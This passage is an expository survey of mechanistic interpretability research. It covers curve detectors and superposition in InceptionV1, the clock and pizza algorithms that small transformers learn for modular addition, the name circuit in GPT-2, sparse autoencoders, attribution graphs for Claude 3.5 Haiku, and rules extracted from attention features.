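They began with feature visualisation, which starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one neuron's activation. For these neurons, the result was always a curve. Such an image shows what activates a neuron most strongly, but the neuron may behave differently on ordinary photographs, so the researchers also looked at photographs across the whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with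 no curve. The labels matched the activations well, and nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly contained the right kind of curve.

The neuron was active for only 11% of image patches, however, and for most of those only weakly. To include the weak activations, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attributed much of the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, and closer inspection did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, the 55% figure leaves some doubt about what the weak activations contribute. The study also does not estimate the share of all curves that the neuron detects, because nearly all image patches fall in the weak or inactive range, where a few labelling mistakes would make the estimate unreliable.

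For better control, the researchers used thousands of simple drawings of curves, varying the radius and orientation. Some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's activation faded as the next one's rose, and together the ten neurons covered all orientations apart from a few gaps. The neurons also responded partially to angles, and more strongly as the researchers rounded off the corner. But changes in a drawing that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, which an explanation in terms of curves does not predict.

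Naming neurons became harder in the next layer. One neuron seemed to detect upward curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so *Curve Detectors* treats it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that such naming decisions are partly subjective.

### Writing the weights by hand

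These experiments describe what the neurons respond to. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how they do it. The circuit contains about 50,000 weights but works on a simple principle. Any short stretch of a gentle curve is almost a straight line, and the direction of that line changes steadily along the curve. The first layers detect edges, and later layers combine these into short lines, longer lines and small curves. A curve neuron has positive weights for lines and small curves that lie along the curve it detects and match its direction at each point, and negative weights for those that point the opposite way.

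Symmetry makes the circuit much easier to describe. The ten neurons use nearly the same arrangement of weights, each rotated to a different angle, and so do many of the neurons that feed into them. Someone who understands one therefore understands most of the others, which makes it more practical to check the circuit's 50,000 weights.

To test the account, Olah set all the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm rather than copying the trained values. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did. They were worse at handling colour and texture, which the trained network had learned to ignore. The researchers then switched off the trained curve neurons in InceptionV1 and put the handmade ones in their place. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, that this "(mostly)" recovered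 the original performance. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* calls the replacement the most exciting part of the Circuits work but describes the results as preliminary.

The copy is much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map. It shows that the algorithm the researchers describe is enough to produce neurons that behave much like the real ones, and that other parts of the network can use them. It does not show that the trained neurons do nothing else. How much the replacement proves also depends on how badly the network performs without any curve neurons, since removing ten of around 10,000 neurons may have little effect. Nanda lists several tests that were still open, such as hand-coding detectors that include colour and applying a stricter form of intervention to the claimed algorithm.

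### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle resemblance between them because feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A rule with the condition "this neuron is active" would therefore apply when an image contained a cat's face, the front of a car or a cat's leg. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can read separately.

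The car detector shows how this can happen. In its own layer, it responds to cars and little else. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car signal spread across a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs, rather than carried by another dedicated car neuron. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer has only as many completely independent directions as it has neurons, but it has far more that are nearly independent. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can use the overall pattern to distinguish them.

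Craven had described a similar difficulty in 1996. The Circuits work added a clear case of a network that first had a separate detector and then mixed it with others, which makes it harder to blame the mixing on poor training. The researchers recognised at the time that, because of this mixing, they could not fully explain InceptionV1 by studying its neurons one by one.

One way to study a neuron that responds to unrelated things is to divide its inputs by meaning. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) took a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders and removed connections until only those needed for one kind of image remained. The neuron needed different connections for terriers than for cylinders. When the researchers instead split the images at random, it needed the same connections for both halves, so the difference was not a by-product of the method.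 They also separated the connections for corners at different angles in an AlexNet neuron that seems to detect circles, which suggests that even neurons with one apparent meaning can have distinct parts.

### Later work on the same network

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualisation helps people understand InceptionV1. Participants chose which of two photographs would activate part of the network more strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing artificial images made by feature visualisation, and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that had strongly activated that part. Guessing would give 50%, so the artificial images were informative, but less so than the photographs.

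*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) looked for detectors of the curve orientations that the ten known curve neurons did not cover. It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Some of these directions matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations. The missing detectors were spread over several neurons, so nobody could find them by examining neurons one at a time. This supports the general form of the first claim in *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions, but not the hope that studying single neurons would usually be enough.

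Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The method split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active directions small, the double direction weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. One would expect this if the neuron combined two separate detectors, although the penalty also influences how the method divides the neuron. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and presents examples without testing systematically how typical they are.

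Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether separate directions are the right units. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, and describing a position on a circle takes two coordinates. A method that allows only single directions needs many detectors to cover the circle, each handling a short stretch. Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks. Their method selects a few blocks for each image, and the values inside a block give a position within it. In tests on artificial data with known structure, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each component, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

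Applied to InceptionV1, the method indicates that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve-shaped structure. The ten neurons and the extra detectors that Gorton found are therefore samples from a single feature with an adjustable angle, which revises the first claim, that an internal feature is a direction. This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, because each neuron still responds to its own range of orientations. A rule about curves would then need a condition on the angle, like the condition on age in a rule about patients, instead of a separate yes-or-no condition for each detector.

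## Modular addition: a whole algorithm recovered from a small network

Nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising a car, so the researchers who studied InceptionV1 had nothing exact to compare their circuits with. Other researchers chose modular addition, a task with a known rule, and a network small enough to run on every possible input. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

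### The network and its delayed success

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and represented each token by 128 numbers. The input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

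The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

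### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It arranges the numbers around circles, as on a clock face. On a circle with frequency k, and with p as the modulus, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. Adding 1 therefore moves k/p of a full turn. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the positions of a and b on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
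2. Combine them to get the position of a + b:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Score every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Do the same on several circles with different frequencies, add the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The algorithm does not need division, because an angle that goes past a full turn comes back to the start. A cosine has its maximum value, 1, when its angle is zero, so the score is highest for the c at the same position on the circle as a + b.

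The same steps work by hand for 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, where the answer should be 2. At frequency 1, each number takes up 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and 6 is at 308.6°, with cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.562 + 0.339 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.270 + 0.704 = 0.975 (after rounding). That is the point at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. These are the scores from step 3, along with those from a second circle:

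| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to get the right answer, but adding the second widens that answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The wider lead matters much more with a modulus of 113, where a single circle would put the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead of its nearest neighbours, and a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the result.

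### The evidence

The first clue was that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

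The researchers then checked how well the formulas fitted the network. The algorithm needs one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, or ten directions in the neurons' activations. These accounted for almost all of the weights between the neurons and the output, leaving a remainder of under 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the activations' variation. The network produces 113 final scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in these scores.

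The researchers also intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, a penalty that is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
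| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also increased loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

Two of the interventions improved the network, which suggests that they removed some interference. The gains are tiny in practice because the network was already almost certain of every answer. The gains also mean that the algorithm describes the network in slightly idealised form, like the 1990s automata that were more accurate than the networks they were extracted from.

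### What happened during the delay

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tested versions of the network from earlier in training. They measured how well each version did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its test results hardly changed, but removing the frequencies harmed its performance more and more. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. The memorised part then faded, and test accuracy rose sharply.

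The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint did not generalise, and with enough training data there was no delay in generalising.

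Testing the network's answers could not have revealed this, since the algorithm was forming while test accuracy stayed low. But the researchers had no way to predict when accuracy would jump, and their method could not forecast it because it relied on frequencies they had found in the finished network.

### Clock or pizza?

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in other networks they trained. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in design could lead to a different algorithm. They used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gave every token the same weight.

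Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies the position of one number by the position of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by shares that also depend on the input. A network with fixed attention can only add the two positions before passing them to its neurons. Zhong and colleagues called the multiplying algorithm the "clock" and the algorithm they found in the fixed-attention network the "pizza".

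The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between a and b. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 7, both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 give 2, and the clock gives that answer a score of 1.00 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5, because 4 and 5 are neighbours, but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite. At frequency 2, however, 3 and 6 are neighbours and the score is 0.90, so using several circles can compensate for pairs that one circle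 scores poorly.

Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness in the fixed-attention network. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 33% of pairs right, and its failures depended on the difference between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91% right. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the single-circle scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks whose attention was somewhere between fixed and fully adjustable. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm, and some seemed to mix the two. By the researchers' strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. They did not work out what the other networks were doing.

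### Are they really different?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are much the same. They grouped neurons by frequency in hundreds of networks and examined each group's inputs as a whole. In both designs, these inputs formed a flat disc, as expected if the network adds the two positions without multiplying them. They found the disc even in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

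Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classified them by what enters the neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that these methods can classify the same network differently. In their fixed-attention network, the clock formula fitted the final scores better than the pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Most neurons also responded weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one, which made up for the pizza algorithm's weakness with opposite numbers. The network could therefore use the pizza algorithm internally while producing outputs that resembled the clock algorithm's.

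If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the multiplying step in the original account needs correcting, but the circles, the few frequencies and the final scoring do not. The original interventions could not have revealed such an error, because a pizza network also depends on a few frequencies and removing them would damage it too.

Networks can run the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Every procedure that led to grokking on modular addition produced the same circle-based algorithm, but the effective number of neurons involved ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Networks that used fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, while those that used more were less affected when the researchers deleted neurons. A list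 of the important neurons in one network may therefore be useless for another that runs the same algorithm.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use only a few if each number is first rewritten as a power of a fixed base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is the remainder of 3³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents, 1 + 3 = 4, and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4, as does 3 × 6 = 18. The networks had turned multiplication into addition and then used circles as before.

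### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The clock and pizza algorithms mostly appeared in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests, much as many rule lists can fit the same records. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations.

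They first found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these parts as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". On average, each part had 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of about 45,500.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms a network could use to compute XOR. One was "either, but not both", and the other was "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

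XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of an XOR network can pass by luck much more easily than one that has to match more than a million scores for modular addition. But the problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem either.

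Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to change an output, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know how a network will behave in new situations, where two explanations that have given the same predictions so far may give different ones.

### From explanations to proofs

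A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

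Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes a lot of computation and no understanding. An explanation allows a shorter proof. If the order of the numbers hardly affects the network, for example, the proof need not check every order separately. It assumes that anything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, so a bad explanation produces a weak guarantee but never a false one. These are averages over 151 networks:

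| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they use a worst-case bound for each small unexplained effect, and these bounds add up. This would be a serious obstacle in a larger network, where there are many more such effects and checking every input is impossible.

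Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the neurons in pizza networks, which earlier work had checked only by trying every input. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, each contributing a thin rectangle. The approximation's actual error was 3% to 5%, but without trying every input, they could prove only that it was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A limit below 100% is better than none, but these limits leave much of the networks' precision unexplained.

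Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the modular addition result to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects, and another team then explained the same kind of network differently. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and turned both earlier explanations and their own into proofs. For shuffles of five objects, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This is good evidence that their account is more complete, at least for those networks, though another explanation might support an equally good proof.

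### From networks to programs

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted small recurrent networks into Python code. Their program, MIPS, first turns a trained network into a finite-state machine, much as Giles and Omlin had done in the 1990s. It then searches for a short logical or arithmetic formula that describes how the machine moves between states.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 when asked to write the code, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Later language models are far better programmers, so the comparison is out of date. But a language model that writes code for a task does not explain how another network performs it. MIPS derives its code from the network, and anyone can then read the code, run it and compare its outputs with the network's.

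### What a rule list would have missed

Suppose someone fits a rule list to the same 3,830 training pairs, using conditions such as "the first number is 3". Every remainder is still possible when only one number is known, so each rule has to name both numbers and covers a single pair. With a modulus of 7, a complete list needs 42 rules and a default for the remaining seven pairs. With a modulus of 113, it needs 12,656 rules and a default.

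A rule list learned from the training pairs would get all of them right and give its default answer for every other pair, which would be correct about one time in 113. It would be a lookup table, like Holte's rule that classifies patients by name. Adding the remainder of a + b as an input variable would fix this, but whoever added it would have to solve the problem first.

The recovered algorithm takes only a few lines of trigonometry and covers all 12,769 pairs. It explains why the network is right about pairs outside its training data and predicts which internal changes will break it. In the pizza version, it also predicts which pairs the network is most likely to get wrong. The angles and frequencies in the algorithm came from the network, since the input contained only unordered tokens.

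At least one full-sized language model has a similar mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses one mechanism, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for ordinary sums and for months, weekdays and hours. The paper argues that finding such a general method is a reason to trust the model with sums it has not seen, as long as the same circuit still controls the output.

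Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit can solve. They also knew the correct answer for every input before they started, which is rarely true of the tasks people give language models.

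## Language models: circuits, internal features and extracted rules

Researchers studying modular addition could run their network on every possible input and knew the right answer to each. Neither is possible with ordinary text, so early work on circuits in language models concentrated on narrow kinds of sentence with an obvious correct ending. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences that contain two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

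### The name circuit in GPT-2

The right answer is "Mary", because John is giving the drink. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The researchers measured its performance by the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

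One way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together carry out roughly this procedure.

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
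| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect that "John" has appeared before |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are disabled |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, then on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that there was no right answer. They took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. If the right name's lead over the other name fell sharply, the head had been sending useful information to that destination. They first chose the output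 as the destination, which identified the name movers, then chose the name movers, which identified the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

Separate experiments tested what each kind of head does. The name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. When the researchers passed a name directly through the weights these heads use for copying, it was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

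To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all components outside it with their averages over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap between the two names' scores. This measure, which they call faithfulness, compares only behaviour, so a circuit can score well while omitting parts that the model uses. For example, disabling all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over their function.

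The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed one class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's normal gap of 3.56. Something outside the circuit must have produced much of the model's behavior in those cases.

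The account also covers only attention heads. The model could not do the task when the researchers disabled the neurons in every layer after the first, but they did not work out what those neurons contribute.

The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. Since the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

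### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A head that acts as a "name mover" in these sentences may do unrelated things in other text, so researchers looked for smaller units with more consistent meanings. Single neurons were a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things, as in InceptionV1.

As with the car signal in that network, the usual explanation is superposition, in which internal features share neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as a sum:

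x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the list of n numbers that represents one token in some layer. Each f is the direction of an internal feature, and each a is its strength. The number of features, m, is much larger than n, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token.

For example, suppose two neurons represent three internal features, whose directions are 120° apart. If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, measuring x along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both seem half as strong as they are. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the information is lost. A network can therefore represent more internal features than it has neurons this way only if those features rarely occur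 together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. Its first part, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list of strengths, z. Its second part, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises

(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. TopK autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the highest strengths and set the rest to zero. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders that turn 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into 73,728 possible internal features.

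Researchers usually name an internal feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common, or asking a language model to look. Early studies of small transformers found internal features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later teams applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

A feature name chosen this way reflects a correlation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on the name task and found internal features that respond mainly when a particular person is the one receiving something. According to the paper, much of the literature would consider that enough to name the features. Showing that the model uses them to choose its answer requires an intervention.

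### Attribution graphs for Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers connected such internal features into diagrams of how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict neurons' outputs from their inputs, so its internal features can replace the neurons. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.

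For a single prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model and record where its attention heads attend.
2. Replace the neurons with the transcoder, keep the attention fixed, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. The combined model now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
3. Draw an arrow from each active internal feature to every later one it affects. The arrow's weight is the first feature's strength times the connection between them, and the weights arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
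4. Delete the parts that matter least, then group similar internal features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained both a memorised link between Dallas and Austin and a longer route that first identified the state. In the longer route, internal features for Dallas activated others for Texas, which combined with a group of features that favour naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

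The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The most convincing test used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

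Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability research website.

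A graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but it can't show why the head attended to "Dallas", because step 1 holds attention fixed. In the name circuit, the graph would leave out the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, which makes them attend to Mary rather than John.

### Attention as a set of rules

To address this gap, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used explicit rules to describe when each internal feature in the output of an attention head in GPT-2 small becomes active. They derived these rules from the head's weights instead of guessing from example passages, because they consider such guesses subjective and often misleading.

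They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 internal features on the output of each of the 144 heads. For each head's input, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. The derivation relates the input features to the output features.

Let Q, K and V be the weights that produce a head's queries, keys and values. At the current token t, the raw score for token i is (Q xₜ) · (K xᵢ), and aᵢ is the resulting share of attention. The head's output is the sum of aᵢ V xᵢ over the current token and all earlier ones. The autoencoder finds the strength of an outgoing internal feature by measuring this output along a direction u and setting negative results to zero.

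Friedman and colleagues replace each x with its own sum of incoming internal features. If fⱼ(xᵢ) is the strength of feature j at token i, and dⱼ is its direction, the input to the outgoing feature becomes

Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ) × value(j), where value(j) = (V dⱼ) · u

and the raw score behind each share of attention becomes

Σ fq(xₜ) × fk(xᵢ) × attention(q, k), where attention(q, k) = (Q dq) · (K dk)

with the sum running over all pairs of incoming features q and k. The value score of an incoming feature is the amount by which it raises or lowers the outgoing one when the head attends to it. The attention score is how strongly a current token containing q attends to a token containing k. Both come from the weights alone and are the same for every text.

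The two scores lead to three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules:** k has a positive value score and q attends to it. If k appears anywhere before q, the outgoing feature becomes active. In the paper's example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" favours "English".
- **Absence rules:** q attends strongly to another feature, k′, that has a negative value score. If k′ is present, it suppresses the outgoing feature. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would count against "English".
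- **Counting rules:** several tokens compete for attention, so the result depends on how often each one occurs.

One outgoing feature in the first layer is active on sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". Its strongest incoming feature is "If", with a value score of 0.139. The attention score between "then" and "If" is 0.132, so the pair "If … then" scores 0.139 × 0.132 = 0.0183. The pair "If … you" scores 0.0122, and the best pair that starts with "Both" scores 0.0082. The pair "If … then" is enough to explain the example sentences, and it can be read as a rule that the feature is active when the current word is "then" and "If" appears earlier.

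### Working out an exception

Another feature in the first layer becomes active at the end of web addresses. Its rule is "://" followed by "com", unless the text also contains "twitter". The paper gives these scores:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is so close to zero that it seems unlikely to suppress anything. But "com" attends to it more strongly than to "://", and the shares of attention have to add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that every incoming feature has a strength of 10 and that no other tokens matter. The raw scores are then 10 × 10 × 0.079 = 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so one "twitter" gets e^1.8, or about six, times as much attention as one "://". The outgoing feature's input would be:

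| Earlier tokens | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Input to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "://" | 100% | – | 1.19 |
| One "://" and one "twitter" | 14% | 86% | 0.11 |
| Two "://" and one "twitter" | 25% | 75% | 0.24 |
| Six "://" and one "twitter" | 50% | 50% | 0.56 |

Nearly all the suppression comes from lost attention rather than from the negative value score. Counting also matters because, in the last two rows, extra copies of "://" regain some of the attention.

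A rule list handles exceptions by putting them first. For example, if "twitter" appears, predict "inactive"; otherwise, if "://" and "com" appear, predict "active". This list would correctly classify the second row of the table, but it would treat the last row as equally inactive, even though the feature's input is five times as large there.

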